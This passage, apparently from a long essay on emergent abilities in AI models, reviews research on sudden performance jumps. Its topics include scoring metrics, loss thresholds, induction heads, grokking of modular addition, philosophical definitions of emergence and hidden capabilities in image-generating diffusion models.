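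The researchers also produced jumps on purpose in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any. In one family of networks, which compressed and reconstructed photographs, the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff, an "ability to reconstruct" suddenly appeared. They got the same effect with networks that classify handwritten characters, by giving credit only when a network classified every character in a group correctly.

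This is strong evidence that a jump on a graph need not reflect a jump in the model. But Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly in the published paper that language models may still have emergent abilities. In the preprint of May 2023, they concluded that the choice of metric creates these abilities, whereas in the published version they say only that it "can" explain them. Schaeffer went further in an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), saying there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". Rescoring answers can't settle that claim, which is about emergence in the philosopher's sense.

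### Partial credit

One reply to the metric objection is that people usually need the whole answer, since an invoice total with one wrong digit is wrong. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, point out that the outcome that matters in many practical and policy settings may be all or nothing. On this view, the steep exact-match curve reflects a real change in how useful the model is as a calculator. But the formula shows that an ability absent in small models isn't necessarily unpredictable, because anyone who had measured p in those models could have predicted roughly where the curve would steepen.

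A model can earn partial credit without adding. If it could only estimate the size of a sum, it would often get the length and first digit of the answer right, which would improve its edit distance. Harding and Sharadin's test, which changes the numbers and checks that the answer changes accordingly, would help distinguish estimating from adding. Edit distance alone does not distinguish them, so its smooth curve could include a fairly abrupt change from one method to the other.

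Wei and colleagues had considered whether the scoring explained the jumps. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer was already improving in models that still scored at chance. But they thought all-or-nothing scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where a model doesn't have to get every part of a long answer right. The finding about multiple-choice grading weakens this argument, since that metric can produce a jump from a single choice.

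Other abilities seem to require a minimum size no matter how they are scored. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all modern language models, can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. The paper presents this as a strong counterexample to the mirage argument. The result refutes the claim that every such threshold comes from the metric, but the threshold for GPT-3's addition could still come from the metric.

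### A threshold in the training loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted test scores against loss instead of model size. Size alone is a poor guide to how much a model has learned, because a small model trained on a lot of text can outperform a large one trained on little. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on up to three trillion tokens and tested copies saved during training. They then trained 28 smaller models on varying amounts of text. All the models had nearly the same design and the same sources of data. Models with the same loss got about the same scores on 12 benchmarks, whatever their size.

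On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, a typical probability of about 11 per cent for the correct next token. Those four were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects), C-Eval (a similar set in Chinese), and the English original and Chinese translation of GSM8K (mathematical word problems). Du and colleagues therefore redefine emergent abilities as those that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have.

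The threshold persisted on MMLU and C-Eval when they used two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. They also found a problem with how others had interpreted the Brier score, where lower is better. On four-option questions, a model that puts all its probability on option A every time averages 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25 per cent scores 0.75. Neither model has learned which answers go with which questions, so an improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 is not progress on the task. They suspect that the smooth Brier curves for LaMDA mostly show this kind of improvement, and that only the largest model did better than guessing. This part of their reply depends on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled the scores.

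The result is less decisive for arithmetic. Du and colleagues applied the continuous metrics only to the two sets of exam questions. They scored the word problems by exact match, so the original objection still applies there. Multiple-choice tests also require a model to answer with the letter of an option, and a jump on MMLU may partly reflect models learning to do this. That can't be the whole explanation, because RACE, a reading test with a similar format, was one of the eight benchmarks on which scores improved from the start. Du and colleagues suggest that RACE is simply easier, since the prompt includes the passage containing the answer.

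### Fine-tuning moves the jump

If smaller models have an ability that their scores do not show, a little training might bring it out. Snell and colleagues tried this while looking for a way to predict jumps. They tested saved copies of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights, with a few-shot prompt and again after fine-tuning on examples of the task. The fine-tuned copies also stayed at chance up to a certain point and then improved, but the improvement began earlier, in copies whose loss before fine-tuning was still higher. The more examples the researchers used, the earlier the improvement began.

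They describe each curve as flat up to a bend and then rising in a straight line:

score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

B is the score at chance, A is the slope after the bend, and E is the loss at which the bend comes. Fine-tuning on D examples changes E, and they found that this formula fits the change:

E(D) = k × (log D)^a + C

The constants k, a and C come from fitting the results of many fine-tuning runs. Setting D to the number of solved examples in the few-shot prompt then gives a prediction of where the bend will come without fine-tuning.

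The prediction used only copies of the 3-billion-weight model, all of which scored at or very near chance when prompted. On MMLU, GSM8K, a test of common sense and a test of grammatical judgement, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the loss at which the larger models rose above chance. Snell and colleagues then left out the better-trained copies to measure how far ahead the method works. On MMLU and GSM8K, it could predict a jump in models trained with about four times as much computation as the best model used for the prediction, and on the other two tests, about twice as much. They also applied the method to a hard programming benchmark on which Meta's Llama 2 models solved almost nothing. They predicted that the series would rise above chance at about 325 billion weights, but had no model of that size to check this.

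So at least some jumps were predictable from models that showed no sign of the ability when prompted. This doesn't prove that those models already had the ability, but Harding and Sharadin accept fine-tuning that takes few resources as indirect evidence that a model did, and the change in weights here could be very simple. Snell and colleagues tried a method that can change each weight matrix only by adding the product of two lists of numbers. For a 3,000 by 3,000 matrix, that means choosing 6,000 numbers instead of nine million. On MMLU, this method moved the bend about as far as full fine-tuning did.

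Changes to the input didn't do the same. On MMLU, the bend stayed in the same place whether the prompt contained five solved examples or none. A learned prefix, a short series of numerical vectors that replaces an ordinary prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged, didn't move it either. If the weaker models had only needed a better prompt, at least one of these changes would probably have helped. But the test was limited, because a longer prefix made training unstable and the prompts didn't include hundreds of examples, which might have had more effect.

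The steady effect of more data also suggests that the models were learning something, because the benefit of fine-tuning should level off after a modest number of examples if it only changed the kind of answer a model gives. Some of the benefit certainly did not come from the ability being tested, since always giving the most common answer in the GSM8K training set scores 2.6 per cent. The researchers allow for such shortcuts separately in their model. They leave open whether fine-tuning brings out existing abilities or speeds up a change that further training would have caused.

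### Same size, same data, different results

Nearly all such graphs show one training run for each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, repeated the runs with hundreds of random seeds, which determine a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with hints marking each digit's position and the answers written backwards, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks split into two groups depending on their seed, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that handled them badly.

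So the same experiment can produce either kind of graph. If the run at one size fails and the run at the next size succeeds, the graph shows a jump. Across all the runs, the share of networks that got at least 20 per cent of the answers right mostly rose gradually with size, even where the most common score jumped. The one abrupt change came when the researchers added layers. Networks with a single layer never managed the longer numbers, however wide the layer was, and highly successful runs first appeared at three layers.

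The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the loss on its worst-predicted token, which varies continuously, so exact-match scoring did not create them. This is the best evidence here of a split in arithmetic performance that remains under a continuous metric, though it comes from small networks trained only on addition.

Training a large language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so for a more realistic test the researchers used Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then retrained the whole model on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5 per cent of the data, most copies of the model with half a billion weights scored close to zero. This is below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, because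 these copies did not give answers in the required form. When MMLU made up 10 per cent of the data, one group of copies still scored close to zero, while another scored 25 per cent or more. Above 20 per cent MMLU, all 80 copies scored around 25 per cent or higher. Every copy of the model with 1.5 billion weights reached that score with 10 per cent MMLU.

In the Qwen experiment, then, the seed mostly determined whether a model learned to give an option as its answer. A model could have known history or law without being able to show it on the test. The networks that failed on 40-digit numbers in the addition experiment had a more serious defect. Even the single-layer networks were perfect on the lengths used in training, but what they had learned did not work for longer numbers. Both experiments are reasons not to treat size alone as the cause of an ability, since two networks with the same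 size, design and data can differ in what they can do.

### Examples in the prompt

The arithmetic prompts of 2022 contained solved sums, which suggests another explanation of the jump. Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. If larger models are better at this, their higher scores on few-shot addition may partly measure how well they use the examples. Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, tested this idea in more than 1,000 experiments, including some without examples in the prompt. They compared base models with models fine-tuned to follow instructions, because they think this fine-tuning lets a model use in-context learning even when the prompt has no examples. They concluded that the supposedly emergent abilities result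 from in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language.

This explanation does not account for the ability to do the arithmetic. Two solved sums can show a model that it should add, but most of what it needs to get other sums right must already be in its weights. A base model that fails without examples may not have recognised the task, so the bare question may have masked the ability. The MMLU result of Snell and colleagues also counts against a general version of the explanation, because the models began to score above chance at about the same point with five examples as with none.

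Some of the disagreement is about the word. Rogers and Luccioni, in a 2024 paper on common claims about language models, list four ways in which researchers define an emergent property:

- a property that a model has although nobody explicitly trained it to have it
- a property that a model learned from its training data
- a property that smaller models lack and larger models have
- a property of the third kind that also appears sharply and unpredictably

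GPT-3's addition could easily meet the first three definitions and fail the fourth, which is the only one the metric objection concerns. Nobody set out to teach GPT-3 to add, it presumably learned from sums in its training text, and the largest model was far better at addition than the smallest.

### What a jump can show about latency

A size curve compares different models. OpenAI trained the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 separately from the 6.7-billion-weight version, so all the weights differ, and no single system went from failing to succeeding. The large model's success is therefore little evidence of whether the small one had a latent ability to add. The small model might lack the ability, have a weak form of it that all-or-nothing scoring hides, or have it but need a different prompt to show it.

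A second curve, showing the same models' scores after fine-tuning, narrows the question. In the experiments by Snell and colleagues, the weakest models failed even after fine-tuning, so there is no reason to credit them with a latent ability. The strongest succeeded with a prompt alone. Serious doubt about whether the training revealed an ability or created one remains only for the models in between, which failed when prompted but succeeded after fine-tuning, and the scores alone can't resolve it.

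Arithmetic shows how large the gap between these curves can be. Wei and colleagues include an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned LaMDA models to write out the intermediate steps of eight-digit additions. This helped models with as few as 40 million weights, over 4,000 times fewer than the GPT-3 model that first managed four- and five-digit sums from a prompt. GPT-3's size was therefore not a minimum for adding long numbers. But the 40-million-weight model had to be taught, so the experiment shows only that addition was latent in the sense that the model could learn it. To find out whether a network already contains a method for adding, researchers have to examine its weights. They have done this in networks small enough to analyze in detail, some of which suddenly start giving correct answers partway through a single training run.

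## Two small networks taken apart: modular addition and repeated text

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the parts of a trained network compute. Some of its most detailed results come from small transformers. Two of these results concern abilities that appear suddenly during training: continuing a passage that repeats itself, and adding numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. In both cases, researchers followed individual networks as they went from failing at the task to succeeding.

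### Two attention heads that continue a repeated passage

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every token in its input, and each layer adds to these numbers. Attention heads carry information from one token's list to another's. At each token, a head computes a "query", compares it with a "key" at every earlier token, and copies information mainly from the tokens whose keys match.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, analysed pairs of heads that continue a sequence repeated from earlier in the text. For example, if each word is one token, they would continue "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" with "sat".

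1. In an early layer, a previous-token head adds to each word a record of the word before it. The list for "sat" now includes the record "cat".
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "cat" compares that word with the records at all the earlier words. The record at "sat" matches.
3. The induction head copies "sat" forward and raises its probability as the next word.

If the model then outputs "sat", the same steps give "on". The method works for any tokens, including random ones, so the heads can't be relying on a memorised list of common word pairs. It also causes characteristic mistakes. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". Models get worse at predicting that first "Mrs Potter" after they acquire induction heads.

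### The sudden improvement, and experiments on its cause

Olsson and colleagues followed this development in 34 transformers. They measured in-context learning as the drop in a model's loss from the 50th token of a text to the 500th, since a model that uses earlier text should predict later tokens better. In models with at least two layers, this drop grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly the 2.5 billionth and 5 billionth training token, then stayed about the same. A drop of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models developed neither, which makes sense because one layer has to write the record before another can read it.

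The shared timing could instead arise because networks learn at this point to combine their layers in general, which would allow many mechanisms besides this one. To test this, the researchers changed some small models so that each key could include part of the previous token's key. This change does the previous-token head's job within a single layer. One-layer models with this change showed the sudden improvement, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual.

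They also removed heads one at a time from small trained models. In models made only of attention layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. The evidence was weaker for small models that also had the usual other layers between the attention layers, and the team ran no removal experiments on its larger models, which had up to 13 billion weights.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) partly fills that gap with an experiment on artificial sequences that a model can predict only by learning from the sequence itself. Removing every induction head reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance performance. A model with 3 billion weights became much worse but stayed above chance, so it probably had another way of doing part of the task. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference to any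 of the models.

In the 13-billion-weight model, Olsson and colleagues found that some induction heads do more than copy. One matched words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another worked on lines such as "March fish: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on the kinds of word in the line. It gave about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier lines whose words were of the same kinds. The researchers could not explain in detail how these heads work.

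### How training builds a pair that is useless in halves

Training adjusts each weight in whatever direction slightly lowers the loss, so it is puzzling that training produces two heads that depend on each other. An induction head has nothing to match without the other head's records, and those records don't help continue a repeated passage unless an induction head uses them.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on random tokens in which the only regularity was one repeated stretch. A previous-token head is no help by itself on this data, but the pair of heads still formed. The previous-token head's usefulness for something else cannot explain this result, but it could explain why that head forms first in ordinary text, where the last two words together predict the next one better than the last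 word alone.

Nanda and colleagues speculate that the random starting weights already contain faint versions of both heads. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all the earlier tokens passes on a little information about the previous one, which may be enough to make a crude induction head slightly useful. Any improvement in one head would then make improving the other more useful. Progress would be slow at first and then speed up, producing a sharp bend in the curve without any sudden event inside the network.

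In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a minimal version of the task with a modified transformer. They proved that training can move the weights in only 19 independent directions, and found in experiments that three of these account for the appearance of the induction head. The time it takes to appear grows with the square of the input's length, so for long inputs, doubling the length roughly quadruples that time. At least in a network this simple, an ability can therefore appear suddenly but at a predictable time.

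### Clock arithmetic, learned late

On a twelve-hour clock, seven hours after eight o'clock is three o'clock. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of tables for operations like this one. Each number was shown as an arbitrary symbol, so the networks could not use its digits.

Their best-known example is division modulo 97, with half the table as training data. The network was almost perfect on the training half in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it barely improved until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to become almost perfect. The researchers named this delayed success "grokking". It did not happen with a more complicated formula, for which the network only memorised its examples, even when it had 95 per cent of the table.

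Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100 per cent after about 10,000 passes through the training data. They then worked out from its weights how it adds.

### How the network adds

The method turns each number into an angle. On a clock with 12 numbers, each unit is 30°, so 8 becomes 240° and 7 becomes 210°. The angles add up to 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, the angle for 3.

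The network has no angles to add directly. It represents a number a by the cosine and sine of its angle wa, where w is the angle per unit, and combines two numbers with identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For 8 and 7, these give a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1, which is the point at 90°. The network then gives every possible answer c a score:

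score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

The score is highest, at 1, when c is the correct answer. But its neighbours come close, and on a circle with 113 numbers they would score 0.998. The network solves this by using several circles with different angles per unit and adding up the scores. Here is how that works for 8 + 7 on the 12-hour clock, with one circle at 30° per unit and another at 150°:

| Possible answer | Score at 30° per unit | Score at 150° per unit | Total |
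|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 or 11 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 or 10 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The second circle cancels the high scores of 2 and 4, so the correct answer now has a clear lead. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed uses five such circles. The numbers from 0 to 112 go round them 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times, and they call these counts the network's key frequencies.

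Their evidence goes beyond resemblance. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs. Removing any one key frequency from the outputs raises the loss considerably, while keeping only the key frequencies lowers it by 70 per cent. The network's last step computes the answer almost entirely from ten quantities, a cosine and a sine for each circle. When the researchers deleted only those ten, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

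### Three phases of training

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the network's final method, they used two measures to look for traces of it in copies of the network saved earlier in training. Restricted loss is the loss when they keep only the key frequencies in the outputs, and it falls as the trigonometric method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when they delete the key frequencies, and it rises as the network comes to depend on the method for pairs it had memorised. They used these measures to divide training into three phases.

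- **Memorisation, up to pass 1,400.** The network learns its training examples by heart. Restricted loss stays high, and deleting the key frequencies does no harm.
- **Circuit formation, from 1,400 to 9,400.** The ordinary training and test losses barely change. Excluded loss climbs steadily and restricted loss begins to fall, so the network is gradually replacing its memorised answers with the trigonometric method.
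- **Cleanup, from 9,400 to 14,000.** The network loses what remains of the memorised answers, and the test loss drops suddenly.

The changeover depends on weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero throughout training. Both methods work on the training examples, but the trigonometric one can do so with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. When the researchers removed weight decay without adding a similar constraint, the network kept failing the test.

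The delay is less important than it looks, because it depends more on the training conditions than on what the network is learning. Nanda and colleagues found that it disappears if the network has enough training examples. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic-like tasks.

All-or-nothing scoring, which can make gradual improvement look sudden, doesn't explain the jump either, because the test loss is continuous and also falls abruptly. Averaging a continuous measure can also hide real jumps. In a related experiment, Nanda and colleagues trained a network on ordinary five-digit addition and found that each of the six digits in the answer improved suddenly, at its own time. In the average loss, these improvements appeared as a series of small bumps, and one was invisible.

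### A latent ability, seen in hindsight

Around pass 9,000, the network failed on new sums even though it already contained most of a method for doing them. In this it was closer to the silent Finn than to the infant in Lisbon. The memorised answers seem to have hidden the method, since the test loss fell when the network lost them. The weights did change between the failure and the success, but in the last phase the changes mostly removed the memorised answers.

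Restricted loss alone would be weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because the filter itself supplies information. The choice of five frequencies out of 56 adds only about 22 bits. But the filter also keeps only those patterns in the outputs that depend on the sum a + b, and it works on the outputs for all 12,769 pairs at once. If only some of those outputs were correct, the filter would carry information from the memorised pairs to unseen pairs with the same sum. Excluded loss doesn't have this problem, because it concerns pairs the network already answered correctly. It shows that the network was increasingly using the trigonometric method to answer them.

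Nobody could have computed either measure during training, because both depend on the key frequencies, which come from the finished network. Other training runs produce different frequencies. A network trained on 40 per cent of the pairs used 17, 43, 49 and 55, none of which appear in the main network. Nanda and colleagues also say they cannot predict when the jump will come. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) outline how developers might track such measures during training and step in when one leaves an agreed range. They report that no published system does all of this at scale.

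### Are heads and frequencies parts in the way that sodium is?

The ability to continue a repeated passage is not emergent by Broad's standard, even though the two attention heads, like sodium and chlorine, produce together what neither has alone. In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues could predict what a pair of heads would do by reading its weights, without running the model. They also did not have to describe a head as "able to continue repeated text when combined with the other", which would create the collapse problem. "Adds a record of the previous word" describes what one head does by itself, and the joint behaviour follows from that, what the other head does, and how the two connect.

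The comparison fails because the parts have different origins. Sodium exists before there is any salt, a chemist can study it in a jar or in other compounds, and any sodium atom will combine with any chlorine atom. Training shapes the parts of a network together, and each fits the others in that network. A previous-token head writes a pattern of numbers that later layers of the same network can use, but the pattern would probably mean nothing in another network. For example, if someone connected the first layer of one addition network to the output layer of the other, the first layer would supply positions on circles that the second network doesn't use. Broad's criterion requires that the constituents also occur in other kinds of whole, and it isn't obvious that a network's parts do.

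Researchers also have some freedom in deciding what counts as a part. Chemists identify sodium by the eleven protons in its nucleus, whatever it is doing. Olsson and colleagues identify an induction head by what it does when the input is a repeated random sequence. They note that GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, seems to get the same result in another way, with an early head that passes on the position of the matching word instead of a record of the word before. The term "induction head" therefore describes what a head does more than how it works. In the addition network, the parts are circles, each spread over many of the network's 512 units. For each of 433 units, a single circle accounts for over 85 per cent of the unit's behaviour. The other 79 fit the scheme less well.

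Another difference is that these networks can be inspected completely. Like Broad's archangel, anyone with a laptop can know every weight and compute the answer to all 12,769 sums. This rules out the fundamental novelty that strong emergentists look for, unless it concerns the hardware. Before 2023, researchers lacked an explanation of how the network produced those answers.

### Two opposite verdicts on the same discovery

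In Taylor's account, whether a property is emergent depends on whether an explanation is available. Before Nanda and colleagues analyzed the network, a researcher could calculate that it would output 17 for 40 + 90, but could not explain why it was right about pairs it had not been trained on. The ability was emergent for that researcher until the analysis explained it, just as the solubility of salt was emergent until it was explained.

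This explanation does more than restate the result, which Taylor would reject, because it uses trigonometry that holds everywhere and correctly implies which parts of the outputs a researcher can delete without harm. The five cosines still leave 5 per cent of the variation unexplained. The explanation also leaves open why training produced those five frequencies, but Taylor's definition only requires an account of how the finished network adds. By that definition, neither modular addition nor copying in small attention-only models is emergent any longer. The heads that match words across three languages are still emergent, until someone explains them.

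Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They come from complexity science, where emergence means that a system has acquired an organisation that a much shorter description captures. Pressure and mass are emergent properties of water because engineers can use them to predict its flow without tracking any molecules. Suddenness is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in this sense. A computer program may do nothing useful until someone adds its last loop, and then work perfectly, but in their view that jump doesn't make its ability emergent. By the same reasoning, a pair of heads doesn't have an emergent ability just because it fails when either head is missing.

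They also think that behaviour alone can't settle the matter for a language model. In physics, complex behaviour can arise from many simple, identical parts. A language model takes in enormous amounts of structured information from its training text, and training adjusts each of its weights individually, so a new ability may just be something the text put there. To call it emergent, they want evidence of simpler variables inside the network that explain its behaviour and let one ignore the individual weights. They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

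- **Scaling:** adding more components produces a new organisation with a short description.
- **Criticality:** the system changes rapidly, as in a phase transition, into a newly organised state.
- **Compression:** the system makes use of compressed internal representations.
- **Novel bases:** it finds a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities.
- **Generalisation:** what it learns on one task helps it with others.

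Krakauer and colleagues are cautious even about promising examples. A transformer trained on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board, which looks like compression. But they point out that another study found something closer to a large collection of rules of thumb, and they see only weak evidence that the network uses the representation to predict moves.

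The addition network does better on some of these conditions. It starts with 113 unrelated symbols and learns to represent each by its position on five circles, which is both a compression and a new alphabet. The deletion experiments show that it uses these circles. It doesn't meet their standard for generalisation, because it can only fill in the rest of one table. They also say that a property hardly counts as emergent if extensive training in effect programmed it, and Nanda and colleagues trained this network only on addition. Induction heads are better candidates for emergence in that respect, because nobody set copying as a goal, although training text is full of repetition and a model that predicts it gets a lower loss.

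So on Taylor's account, the ability stopped being emergent when the trigonometric method was discovered, while Krakauer and colleagues' account treats that discovery as the best evidence that the ability is emergent. Both sides could accept every fact about the network and still disagree about whether "emergent" should mean that an explanation is missing or that a higher-level explanation succeeds. Krakauer and colleagues' usage is more helpful for the question of latency because it leads researchers to look for a mechanism inside the network, and a mechanism can be present before it shows in test scores.

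### Looking for abilities in larger models

Nobody has explained a full-size language model as completely as the addition network, but researchers can remove parts of a model and see which abilities get worse. A 2026 study by Bair and others, as described in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?* (Nguyen, Bair and Kolter, 2026), found small sets of attention heads whose removal badly damages one ability and leaves unrelated ones mostly intact.

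Nguyen and colleagues looked for heads whose removal makes a model better. They used three models of about three billion weights each, small by current standards, and four tests covering arithmetic, programming and language. For each combination of model and test, they removed every head one at a time on one set of questions, kept the ten most promising, and tested all groups of up to three of them. They then measured the effect of removing the best group on new questions. Scores improved in all twelve combinations. Most gains were around two percentage points, but SmolLM3's arithmetic score rose from 70.4 to 83.5 per cent and Llama 3.2's from 68.0 to 74.3.

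Even in a model with a thousand heads, choosing which three to remove takes only about 27 bits of information, far too few to contain a method for arithmetic. Most of what SmolLM3 needed to get those extra sums right must therefore have been in its other weights already, as in the addition network before cleanup. The heads may have interfered with the calculation itself, or only with how the model presented its answer. Nguyen and colleagues say that removing a head doesn't reveal what it computes. They offer a possible explanation of how such heads arise, though they don't claim that this is what happened in SmolLM3. They prove that when a simplified model learns two tasks with conflicting demands, training can concentrate the conflict in one head. Removing that head helps one task and harms the other, even though training found the best compromise between them.

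Experiments that damage an ability are also easy to overinterpret, because a part can be necessary for an ability without containing it. For example, a head can be essential to arithmetic because it passes on the numbers that other parts add. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which the layers where a standard tracing method seemed to locate a fact were not the best ones to change to edit that fact. A model may also have a backup, as the 3-billion-weight model seemed to when it stayed above chance without any induction heads.

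Some developers try to choose in advance where in a network an ability will form. Barez and colleagues describe gradient routing, a training method in which examples of a chosen subject change only a designated part of the network. The ability related to that subject then forms in that part, where developers can later switch it off. That part is still a product of the same training as the rest of the network, but its boundary doesn't depend on how a researcher interprets the finished network.

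## An image generator that learns a combination before it will draw it on request

The addition network contained most of a method for new sums before it could answer them, but researchers discovered this only by using measures derived from the finished network. With some image generators, researchers can make an unfinished network produce the right image while ordinary prompts still fail.

These generators are diffusion models. Developers train them by adding random noise to pictures and adjusting the network's weights until it predicts the noise well. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, guided by a prompt. Such models can often combine things that never appeared together in training, but not reliably. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from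 the image generator Stable Diffusion. It drew lizards in new colours, but when prompted for a panda in a new colour, it changed the background or the lighting instead.

### Small blue circles

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on pictures 32 pixels square, each showing one circle. The circles were large and red, large and blue, or small and red, with 2,048 pictures of each kind. No training picture showed a small blue circle. The prompts gave colour and size as numbers, so a model couldn't fail by misreading words. A separate network judged whether the generated circles were small and blue.

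The researchers call each property that varies, here color and size, a "concept", and they plot a model's progress in "concept space", which has one axis for each concept. One axis runs from red to blue and the other from large to small, so the four kinds of circle are the corners of a square. A model's drawings for the same prompt at successive points in training form a path across this square.

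The "concept signal" measures how much a picture changes when one concept changes. If z is the list of concept values and G turns that list into a picture, the signal for concept i is

σᵢ = |∂G(z)/∂zᵢ|

A sharper contrast between red and blue strengthens the signal for colour, and a bigger gap between large and small strengthens the signal for size. Training penalises errors in the picture, so learning the concept with the stronger signal reduces the penalty more. Park and colleagues found that the model learns that concept faster.

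When the prompt specifies a small blue circle, the path first heads towards the wrong corner. The model draws small red circles if size has the stronger signal, or large blue ones if colour does. The path then turns sharply towards the missing corner. Just after the turn, the pictures are still wrong, but Park and colleagues suspected that the model could already vary colour and size separately.

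### The same weights with a different input

To find out, the researchers took copies saved during five training runs and tried two alternatives to the ordinary prompt. One was "overprompting", or specifying a stronger blue than usual. If the usual blue was 0.4 red, 0.4 green and 0.6 blue, they tried five values ranging from that to 0.05 red, 0.05 green and 0.95 blue, and reported the best result.

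The other, a "linear latent intervention", alters the network's internal state. A small part of the network, the embedding module, turns the prompt into a list of numbers h. The researchers passed a strong blue and a large size through this module to find the direction for each, and measured how much of h lay along those directions. They then strengthened the blue part and weakened the large part:

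h′ = h + α h_blue − β h_large

They tried four values each for α and β.

With ordinary prompts, some runs produced small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, while others never did. Both alternatives worked consistently across runs from about 6,000 steps, which was also when the path turned. Before the turn, neither alternative worked, and neither did classifier-free guidance, a standard technique for strengthening a prompt's influence.

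So a copy saved at 7,000 steps can succeed or fail depending on the input, with the same weights either way. This is a masked ability, like that of the tennis player without a racquet. In the runs where ordinary prompts never worked, the ability stayed masked.

The way the network processes its prompt may be masking the ability. Park and colleagues took the embedding module from the end of training and put it into earlier copies of the network from the same run. In some runs, ordinary prompts then began to work at about the same point in training as the other two methods, so the rest of the network must already have been able to draw small blue circles. In other runs, the transplant failed. Where it succeeded, a part of one network worked in another, which is roughly what Broad required of constituents, although both were the same network at different stages of training.

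Park and colleagues contrast this with the addition network, whose answers improved suddenly although its method had formed gradually. They think the ability to combine colour and size arises suddenly even inside the image generator. That is less certain than the order of events, because they counted a picture as correct only when both its colour and size were right.

### From circles to faces

Captions in real training data often omit details. People rarely write "red" under a photograph of a strawberry, and Park and colleagues show a generator drawing a red strawberry when the prompt said yellow. They imitated these omissions with circles and triangles, leaving blue triangles out of training and deleting the colour from half the prompts for red triangles. Ordinary prompts for a blue triangle still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps, while overprompting reached 100 per cent accuracy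 after about 1,000.

They also trained models on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. When they withheld images of women wearing hats, changing the model's internal states began to produce such images at around 500,000 training steps, while ordinary prompts still didn't do so reliably after two million. When they withheld smiling women instead, the path made its turn, but the model never fully succeeded with ordinary prompts. In a small trial with Stable Diffusion, overprompting helped produce a triangular credit card. That trial used a finished model, so it doesn't show when the ability formed.

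They hypothesize from this that generative models in general acquire hidden abilities suddenly and consistently during training, and that ordinary prompts may fail to reveal them. They admit that their evidence comes mainly from artificial pictures with few concepts. The hat experiment suggests that hidden combinations also occur with photographs, but the evidence for consistency comes mostly from the coloured shapes.

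### When success on the whole is a product

Okawa and colleagues worked with three concepts: shape, colour and size. They trained a model on images of large red circles and of three other kinds of object, each differing from a large red circle in one concept. A small blue triangle therefore differs from everything in the training data in at least two concepts. The model learned combinations one concept away from its training data at around the 20th pass through the data. It learned small blue triangles quite suddenly, at around the 40th pass.

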